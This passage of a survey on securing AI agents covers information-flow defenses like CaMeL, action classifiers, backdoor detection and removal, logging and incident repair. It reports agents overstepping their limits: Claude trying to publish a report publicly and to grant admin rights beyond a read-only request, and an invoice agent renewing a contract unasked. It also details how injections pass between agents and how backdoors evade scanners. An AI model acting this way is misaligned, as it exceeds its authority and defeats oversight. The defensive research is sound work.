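Planning in advance also makes tasks harder to complete. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, but CaMeL's planner has to write code for output it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add a full description of each tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. Even then, on a benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average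 loss was 13.4 points. The tests ran without data policies, so these losses come from separation alone. A company that also used the labels would probably see a larger loss.

### The 2026 successors

Several newer systems try to reduce these losses or close gaps in the original design. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with other systems that track where data came from. One of these, Agent-Sentry, checks whether untrusted sources have influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

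Garby and colleagues built an interpreter and verified its security rules with a computer-checked proof. The interpreter lets a program endorse an untrusted value by explicitly declaring it trustworthy for a particular use. An agent can then pay a bill whose details come from a file, and a reviewer can see where the program made the exception. Their agent completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

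Peters-Gill and colleagues studied agents that give each other work. In one test, an orchestrating agent took data from a database agent, summarised it and asked a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. All three used CaMeL. An injection in the database passed through the first two agents as data, then became part of the notification agent's instructions, and that agent sent the data to an outsider. Each agent followed its own rules, but the system did not keep track of where the text came from as it passed between them.

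Multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter keeps tool results out of the instruction channel. The table shows the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded, again with no data policies enabled.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
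| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Multi-CaMeL lowered success on the industrial tasks by another 3.2 points. The two newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without added defenses, so the results provide little evidence of how much CaMeL would help them against an attacker who adapts.

A third successor, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), checks the program before it runs. CaMeL examines each tool call as it happens, so it may spend a long time on a task before refusing the last step. It also has no natural way to require that one action follow another. *CaMeLoT* turns the program into a map of its possible steps and uses software called a model checker to search the map for rule violations. If the checker finds one, the planning model can revise the program before any tool has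 run.

In a simulated security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, including one that disconnected a computer before anyone had approved it, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose mostly rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test demonstrates CaMeLoT's new abilities but isn't a fair comparison. CaMeLoT can't replace CaMeL's checks, because some facts, such as who may currently read a file, are known only when the program runs.

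### Classifiers that screen inputs and actions

A fixed rule can check an address against a list, but it can't judge whether an action makes sense. Classifiers can try to. Some check incoming text for injections, and others check the action an agent is about to take.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier of the second kind in place of routine permission prompts. Inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. In another case, Claude tried to grant full administrative control when a user had asked for read-only access to billing data. A rule could forbid either action, but only if someone had anticipated it.

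In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers approved and missed 6 that they stopped. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier caught alone.

The classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and attackers can search for the kind it misses. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attempts against auto mode succeeded. But the average success rate against the same Claude models without the permission checks was only 0.09%, so auto mode had hardly any attacks to stop.

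Willison describes an attack that would be hard for any such classifier to catch. The instructions for testing a software package tell the agent to first run a helper program, which steals data. The command looks like normal setup, and the harmful code may never be included in the classifier's input. A sandbox with no network access would stop the theft without having to detect the attack. However, it would not prevent the agent from overwriting the wrong file in its own folder, a mistake that a classifier might catch.

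OpenAI advises that a reviewing model can flag unclear cases but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. For the sales assistant, code should enforce the ban on sending contracts to strangers, while a classifier can look for odd requests among the messages the code permits.

### The same controls with a backdoored model

Suppose the company has built its assistant on a downloaded model with a backdoor. The controls that limit the model's access still work, because they don't depend on the model behaving well.

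| Control | Does it still bind a backdoored model? |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Yes. The model can't use access it doesn't have |
| Sandbox | Yes, except for files inside it |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Yes, if no approved site can carry the data away |
| Fixed versions | No. They keep the doctored model in place if the company approved it |
| Human confirmation | Yes, if the person notices the harmful call |
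| Classifier on actions | Often, provided it runs on a different, uncompromised model |
| Classifier on inputs | Poorly, since a trigger can be an ordinary word |
| CaMeL | Partly, depending on where the trigger appears |

The attacks in Hu and colleagues' pretraining study made the agent download and run a script. A sandbox with no network access would block the download. Zhang and Pei's agents sent personal data to the attacker's server. Limiting the agent to a short list of permitted sites would prevent this. One of the *Kerkoporta* backdoors deleted the user's working files. Those files are normally inside the sandbox, so the company would need to set the folder to forbid deletion or keep copies elsewhere.

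To apply the Rule of Two against a backdoor, the company has to remove the assistant's access to private data or its ability to act unsupervised. Keeping strangers' emails away from the assistant protects it from injections, but a backdoor's trigger can be a date or a word in the manager's own request.

CaMeL's protection depends on where the trigger is, because CaMeL trusts the planning model. A trigger in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools. If the trigger is in the manager's request, the planning model can write the attacker's chosen action into the program, and keeping the email away from the planning model doesn't prevent this.

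The data policies can still stop some of these programs. CaMeLoT trusts any value that the planning model writes itself, so if the model writes an attacker's address into the program, the address would pass a check on sources. The check on readers would stop the program from sending Brandt's contract there, because the attacker isn't permitted to read it. But a policy for payments may check only that the account number and amount come from trusted sources, and a backdoored planner can supply both.

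A hostile planner could also exploit gaps in the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. A program can therefore reveal whether a bank balance is above some figure by leaving a variable unchanged only if the balance is above it. Their own interpreter closes this gap, and they prove that even a fully compromised planner cannot violate the tool policies as long as its program contains no endorsements. But a hostile planner can write endorsements, so the harness has to restrict those separately. These conclusions follow from the designs and were not tested in the benchmark runs, which all used ordinary models.

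### Harm within the granted rights

Access rules limit what an agent may reach, but they don't stop it from saying something false. An email could lead the sales assistant to tell the manager falsely that Keller has cancelled an order. The assistant could do this without opening a forbidden file or writing to a stranger. CaMeL would correctly record that the summary came from an outside email, but the manager could still believe it and stop the delivery. Meta says its rule does not cover false answers, and OpenAI warns that an injection can still make an answer inaccurate in Lockdown Mode.

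Sometimes the user has authorised the kind of action the attacker wants. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent involved the same task, in which the user asks it to read a file and make the payment described there. The attacker replaced the contents of the file. The CaMeL researchers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. A rule that blocked it would also have to block every payment based on an untrusted file, including legitimate ones.

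An agent can cause this kind of harm without an attacker. OpenAI describes an agent that processes a company's invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent pays for a renewal so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI proposes requiring separate approval for new commitments, which works only if the payment system can distinguish a renewal from an ordinary invoice.

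The sales assistant could do something similar by offering Keller a 40% discount in a message to an approved address. The company could have ordinary code insert prices from the current list and reject any others. The message might still promise delivery by Friday, which no rule about files or recipients would catch.

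## How is a compromise found and repaired?

If a stranger obtains one of the sales company's contracts, the cause could be a malicious email, a false note in the agent's memory, a plugin or the model itself. A backdoor in the model is harder to find than an email or a note because it is a pattern spread across billions of parameters, not text that someone can read. The company therefore has to start checking for backdoors before it deploys the model.

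### Checking data and models on arrival

Provenance records show where a dataset or model came from and who has changed it since. If a website turns out to have hosted poisoned documents, a developer can use these records to look up which training runs included data from that site, although the records don't show whether a given document is poisoned.

Integrity checks detect changes to a downloaded file. The publisher posts a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and the downloader recomputes the hash and compares the two. A dataset made of web links needs a hash for every page, because a page can change after somebody compiles the list.

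Companies also need these checks on their own servers. In a position paper on monitoring, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the registry where a company stores its approved models. The attacker uploads an altered model labeled as the latest version, and the agent loads it at the next restart. Checking the model's hash just before loading would stop this, if the company keeps the list of correct hashes somewhere the attacker can't reach.

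A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher released. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the hash will still match. LiteLLM's October release had the same problem, since it was signed but malicious.

Filtering can remove some poison before training. These filters look for anomalies, such as strings to which a language model assigns very low probability. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary data is full of harmless anomalies, so such filters raise false alarms. The filters also have little to detect when the trigger is an ordinary company name and the poison is fluent technical prose, as in Hu and colleagues' strongest attack. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that teaches a model chosen responses to particular prompts without showing them in the training data, so a filter that searches for the planted behaviour would find nothing.

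### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Capability tests measure a model's performance on ordinary inputs, which a good backdoor does not affect. Souly and colleagues tested a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model and its clean original on eight standard benchmarks. No score differed by more than one percentage point, and four of the eight were slightly higher for the backdoored model.

In a smaller test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, with and without 100 poisoned ones. The original model answered 95% of questions correctly on an easy science test. Accuracy fell to 50% for the clean version and 75% for the poisoned version. The poisoned version's accuracy may have fallen less because its training data was more varied. A buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by this score would have picked the backdoored one.

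Running more tests helps only if some of them contain the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. For a random string that the attacker invented, the chance is practically zero. A company is more likely to find a trigger aimed at its own staff if it tests the model on its own file names and typical requests, and records every tool call.

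A tester might also accidentally enter a string similar to the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that a freshly poisoned model sometimes reacted to such strings. Further training on clean data quickly removed these false reactions, but weakened the backdoor itself only slowly. Poison introduced early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

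Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and searches for an input that produces it. Piccolo, a scanner from 2022, represents the input as an adjustable mixture of words instead of a fixed text. It shifts the mixture step by step to make the suspicious output more likely, and the words that end up dominating the mixture are candidate triggers.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) tested Piccolo on backdoors that fired only when several chosen strings all appeared in the input. The defender used Piccolo's candidates to write likely triggers, checked whether they produced the planted response, and trained a second model on the results to recognise triggers.

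With one or two strings, learning the rule took no more examples than when Kaneko gave the defender correct labels. With three to eight, it took roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to learn the rule even from 10,000 examples.

Kaneko gave Piccolo the exact response that the backdoor produced, which a real defender wouldn't know. A company could instead search for inputs that lead to dangerous tool calls, such as sending a file to an unknown server, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

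Kaneko's main result is a proof about what a defender could learn in principle. Let *V*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker teaches the model this rule through a set *S* of labelled examples. If *B* checks whether the backdoor fires, then

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a trigger detector that makes no more mistakes than the backdoor does. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain a comparable detector. Any rule that an attacker can teach through labels is therefore one that a defender can learn from labels.

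The experimental results agree with the proof. Kaneko trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to respond when one secret position in a list of 16 numbers held a large value. The backdoors classified new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' detectors reached 85% to 93%. When the secret rule depended on all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, the backdoors and the detectors both stayed near 50%, so the attack failed as well as the detection.

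In practice, the defender rarely has the labelled examples, because a company that has never seen its model misbehave has no known triggers to learn from. The proof also assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs that later set off the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' attack doesn't appear to meet this condition, because the model was trained on technical prose and then carried out an agent's tasks.

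### A limit on what any scanner can guarantee

The best-known theoretical limit on detecting backdoors applies when the attacker trains the whole model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any refused application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering a few digits in the amount requested.

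One of their constructions works on any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The firm adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature for the rest, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Only the firm has the key needed to produce such signatures. Without the key, no feasible computation can find an input on which the altered classifier and the original differ, even if the bank has the full code. The bank might still notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

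The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model. One of them classifies an input *x* by the sign of

Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors *gᵢ* at random and then learns the weights *wᵢ*, but a dishonest trainer draws the vectors from a distribution that looks random and depends on a secret vector. Adding that vector to *x* shifts every angle by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. To tell the two distributions apart, the bank would have to solve a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof for the other model, a network with one hidden layer, relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA.

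No scanner can therefore promise to find every backdoor that a dishonest trainer might plant. Poisoned web text may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would fall short of their standard for undetectability, because statistical methods can pick up its traces. Their proofs for inspectors who have the weights also don't cover language models, but Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The theory is therefore most worrying for a company that downloads a finished model from an unknown publisher.

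Further training may not help against such a publisher. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how changing it would affect the output, and the rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any one weight has no effect. A buyer who tried to fine-tune it would at least notice that its behavior didn't change.

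Goldwasser and colleagues also consider asking the trainer for a cryptographic proof that the training followed the agreed procedure, with the buyer supplying the random numbers. The buyer would then not need to detect a compromise. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach suits buyers who can specify the whole procedure, which most can't.

### Does more clean training remove a backdoor?

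In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the effect of clean training on a backdoor depended on the kind of training. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model that switched to German when a trigger appeared, further pretraining weakened the backdoor roughly logarithmically, so each additional drop took much more training than the last. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first also faded at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed into the data.

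Fine-tuning was more effective. When all the poisoned data came at the start of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero. The team also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred of these examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it near zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

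The simulated safety training is an easy test because the researchers knew that the planted behaviour was to answer in German and trained directly against it. A defender who doesn't know the behaviour may choose clean data that doesn't cover it. Boisvert and colleagues' backdoor, for instance, survived reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Souly and colleagues also cite earlier Anthropic work in which backdoors survived safety training, particularly in larger models that reasoned in hidden text.

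### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (August 2026) tests a method for removing a backdoor when defenders don't know its trigger. The defenders plant a second backdoor and then remove it through training, hoping that the hidden one disappears as well.

The study used one open model, Qwen3-8B, on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The hidden triggers were a city or network address in the standing instructions, or the language or formal tone of the user's request. The planted actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The researchers also trained the model to write a particular phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so they could measure recognition and action separately.

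1. The researchers planted a hidden backdoor, A.
2. They planted a defensive backdoor, B, with a different trigger and a different action.
3. They trained the model to behave normally when B's trigger appeared.

They tried 115 pairs of backdoors in the second step, and B failed to take hold in 15 of them. In the other 100, planting B had these effects on A:

| Result for A | Runs |
|---|---|
| Erased | 56 |
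| Rerouted: the model recognised A's trigger but no longer took A's action | 19 |
| Partly survived | 10 |
| Persisted | 15 |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted runs, A's trigger set off B's action at least half the time. A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. A defender can't use this directly without knowing the hidden trigger's type.

The third step removed most of what remained. A's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the training taught the model to continue with its task, and in 14 of 18 when it taught the model to name B's trigger and refuse. These runs disproportionately involved backdoors that had not fully persisted after the second step, so the results probably overstate how well the method works.

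A model can also stop carrying out a planted action but still recognise the trigger. In three models that learned to name B's trigger and refuse, recognition stayed at 100% and B's action disappeared. Those models were trained to do exactly this, so the rerouted runs are better evidence about hidden backdoors. In those runs, the model typically still recognised A's trigger every time. The researchers also examined the internal activity of one cleaned model. It responded harmlessly to A's trigger, but words associated with the backdoor were still among the ten highest-ranked in some of its layers. The study doesn't test whether later training could reconnect that recognition to a harmful action.

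Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model contained two to four backdoors, planting B erased only 36% of them. Directly training one known backdoor out of the model removed the others in 52 of 60 cases.

The examples used to plant a backdoor also affect how long it lasts. Researchers rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors using example conversations written by a different model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but planting backdoor B erased four of the five. How reliably a backdoor fires is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to remove.

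The researchers could tell what had happened to A only because they knew its trigger. A company that tries the method on a suspicious download won't know whether its model belongs with the 56 or the 15. Even a backdoor counted as "erased" could still fire in up to 5% of triggered tests. The method can also damage the model. At the study's default settings, planting a backdoor cut success on ordinary tasks to 4% or less for two of seven combinations of trigger and action. Replacing the model is safer for a company that can use another one.

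### Which records reveal an attack at runtime

The Frontier Model Forum notes that an agent's actions pass through the harness, which makes it a natural place to keep logs. Zhang and colleagues argue that deployers should expect some attacks to succeed and should record enough to reconstruct them. Their scheme covers 14 kinds of threat across eight stages of an agent's work, but it leaves out attacks on training before release. It is a proposal in a position paper and has no measured detection rate. The records below are the most useful for the attacks in earlier sections.

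| Record | What to keep | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Source, author, date and a hash of each passage | Which email or page carried an injection |
| Tool calls | Every argument, the account used and any approval | A contract sent to a new address |
| Memory changes | The entry, a hash of its new value and its author | A note that came from a stranger's email |
| Memory use | Which entries the agent read for each answer | The note that led to a wrong action |
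| Plugins | Versions, suppliers and configuration changes | An update just before the trouble began |

To trace the false invoice preference, an investigator would start with Thursday's send call and its unexpected extra address. They would then use the record of memory use to find the note, and the record of memory changes to find Monday's session and the email. If the harness lists only the assistant as the note's author, the investigator can't trace the note any further.

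The company should keep a copy of whatever the agent read before a consequential action, since an attacker can edit or delete the original. A hash can prove that a page has changed, but it can't be used to recover the old text.

Some attacks show up only when a company compares two sets of records. A company that kept only the agent's records would have missed the postmark-mcp theft, because the thief's address appeared only in the mail server's log.

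A backdoored model may make a harmful tool call that nothing in its context explains. An investigator can replay the saved context several times in a sandbox, on the same model and on an unrelated one. If only the original model makes the call, its weights may be compromised. This is weak evidence by itself, because a prompt injection may also work on one model and fail on another.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that suspicious instructions can look just like legitimate ones, so sensitive detectors will raise many false alarms. They suggest running fast, fixed checks on everything and using a language model only for doubtful cases, since inspecting every step with a model slows the agent down. Logs can also expose sensitive data. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an AI travel agent's logs store a customer's full card number and security code in plain text. A company has to mask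 such secrets while keeping the addresses and file names that an investigator would need.

### Repairing a hijacked email assistant

If the logs show that a malicious email made the sales assistant send Brandt's contract to a stranger, the company can do most of the repair itself.

1. **Stop the assistant.** Staff pause it, including any scheduled jobs, and save its logs and memory before changing anything.
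2. **Revoke its credentials.** They cancel the tokens for mail and the shared drive, along with any password in the files it opened. They then check that the old credentials no longer work. LiteLLM's October attack began with an exposed key that nobody had cancelled.
3. **Remove the source.** They delete the email and search other mailboxes for copies. Otherwise the assistant may retrieve the same text the next time somebody asks a related question.
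4. **Clear the memory.** They delete every entry that came from the email and any later notes that built on it. If the records don't show which entries those are, they restore the memory from before the email arrived and lose some legitimate notes. Deleting the email alone isn't enough because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has gone.
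5. **Check what left the company.** They compare the assistant's records with those of the mail server and the network. EchoLeak sent its data out through an image request, so a search of sent mail would have found nothing. The company then has to tell Brandt, because it can't get the contract back.

Before restarting the agent, the company can replay the email in a sandbox with the new limits in place. Fixed rules should block the send even if the model tries it. The model is as vulnerable as before, so passing this test doesn't mean it's safe against a reworded email.

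### Repairing a backdoored model

If the investigation suggests that the model is the source of the compromise, the company still has to contain the damage, revoke credentials and check what the agent sent. The rest of the repair takes longer and may involve people with no connection to the company.

1. **Withdraw the model.** The developer stops serving it and keeps a copy for study. Each deployer switches to a different model or turns off its agents. If the weights are public, deleting the download page does nothing about existing copies.
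2. **Work out how long it was in use.** The hostile email gives a date from which to search the logs. A backdoor may have fired at any time since the model went into service, and without the trigger, investigators have to look for the harmful action instead.
3. **Find where the backdoor entered.** Retraining on the same data could plant it again. The developer needs provenance records to find the suspect documents, fine-tuning examples or supplier, and to choose an earlier version of the weights from before they came in.
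4. **Retrain or replace it.** A deployer with a downloaded model can usually replace it faster than repair it. A developer may have to retrain from the last version it trusts. Training the backdoor away is cheaper, but nobody can confirm that it worked without knowing the trigger.
5. **Check everything built on it.** This includes fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions, and any model trained on the original's outputs. Each needs its own test, since compression or fine-tuning can wake a dormant backdoor.

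Adapters make the fifth step harder. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without replacing it. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues note that people commonly share adapters online and that an attacker can publish a doctored one. The company may then find that the base model is clean and conclude that it was wrong about the cause. It has to keep a record of every adapter and check the base model together with the adapters that were running.

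### Who has to do what

The Frontier Model Forum describes agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, tool and harness providers, outside services and users. On that view, the work of the two repairs divides roughly as follows.

| Party | Hijacked assistant | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Train later models on the attack | Withdraw, investigate, retrain and warn deployers |
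| Deployer | Stop, clean, check and restart the agent | Switch models and check its own versions and logs |
| Plugin supplier | Withdraw a hostile version and warn customers | Check any product that includes the model |
| User | Report odd behaviour and withdraw permissions | Report odd behaviour and review what the agent did for them |

The role of plugin suppliers is the least settled. The Forum's brief gives specific tasks to developers and deployers, but it only defines tool and harness providers and gives them no tasks. The table bases their tasks on what only they can do, such as withdrawing a bad release. After the March attack, LiteLLM investigated and published its findings. The developer of postmark-mcp, who was behind the theft, deleted the package, so its customers had to find out for themselves whether they had installed it.

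Users have a limited role because they rarely see the agent's context or logs. The Forum points out that a failure does more damage when the user has granted more permissions. This is a good reason to grant fewer, but a sales manager who approves access to the shared drive can't judge how well the model resists injections.

The evidence is also split between the deployer, who has the logs, and the developer of a closed model, who has the weights and training records. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't audit rigorously under these conditions, and ask cloud providers to offer controlled access to the signals that investigators need. Until they do, a deployer who suspects a backdoor in a closed model has to send the developer examples, which may contain customers' data, and wait for an answer.

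With open models, it can be hard even to identify the developer. One organisation may train the base model, a third party may fine-tune and publish it, and the company may fine-tune it again on its own records. If that last step activates a dormant backdoor, as in the FAB attack, the publisher can point out that the model passed its tests, and the company can point out that its training data had nothing wrong with it.
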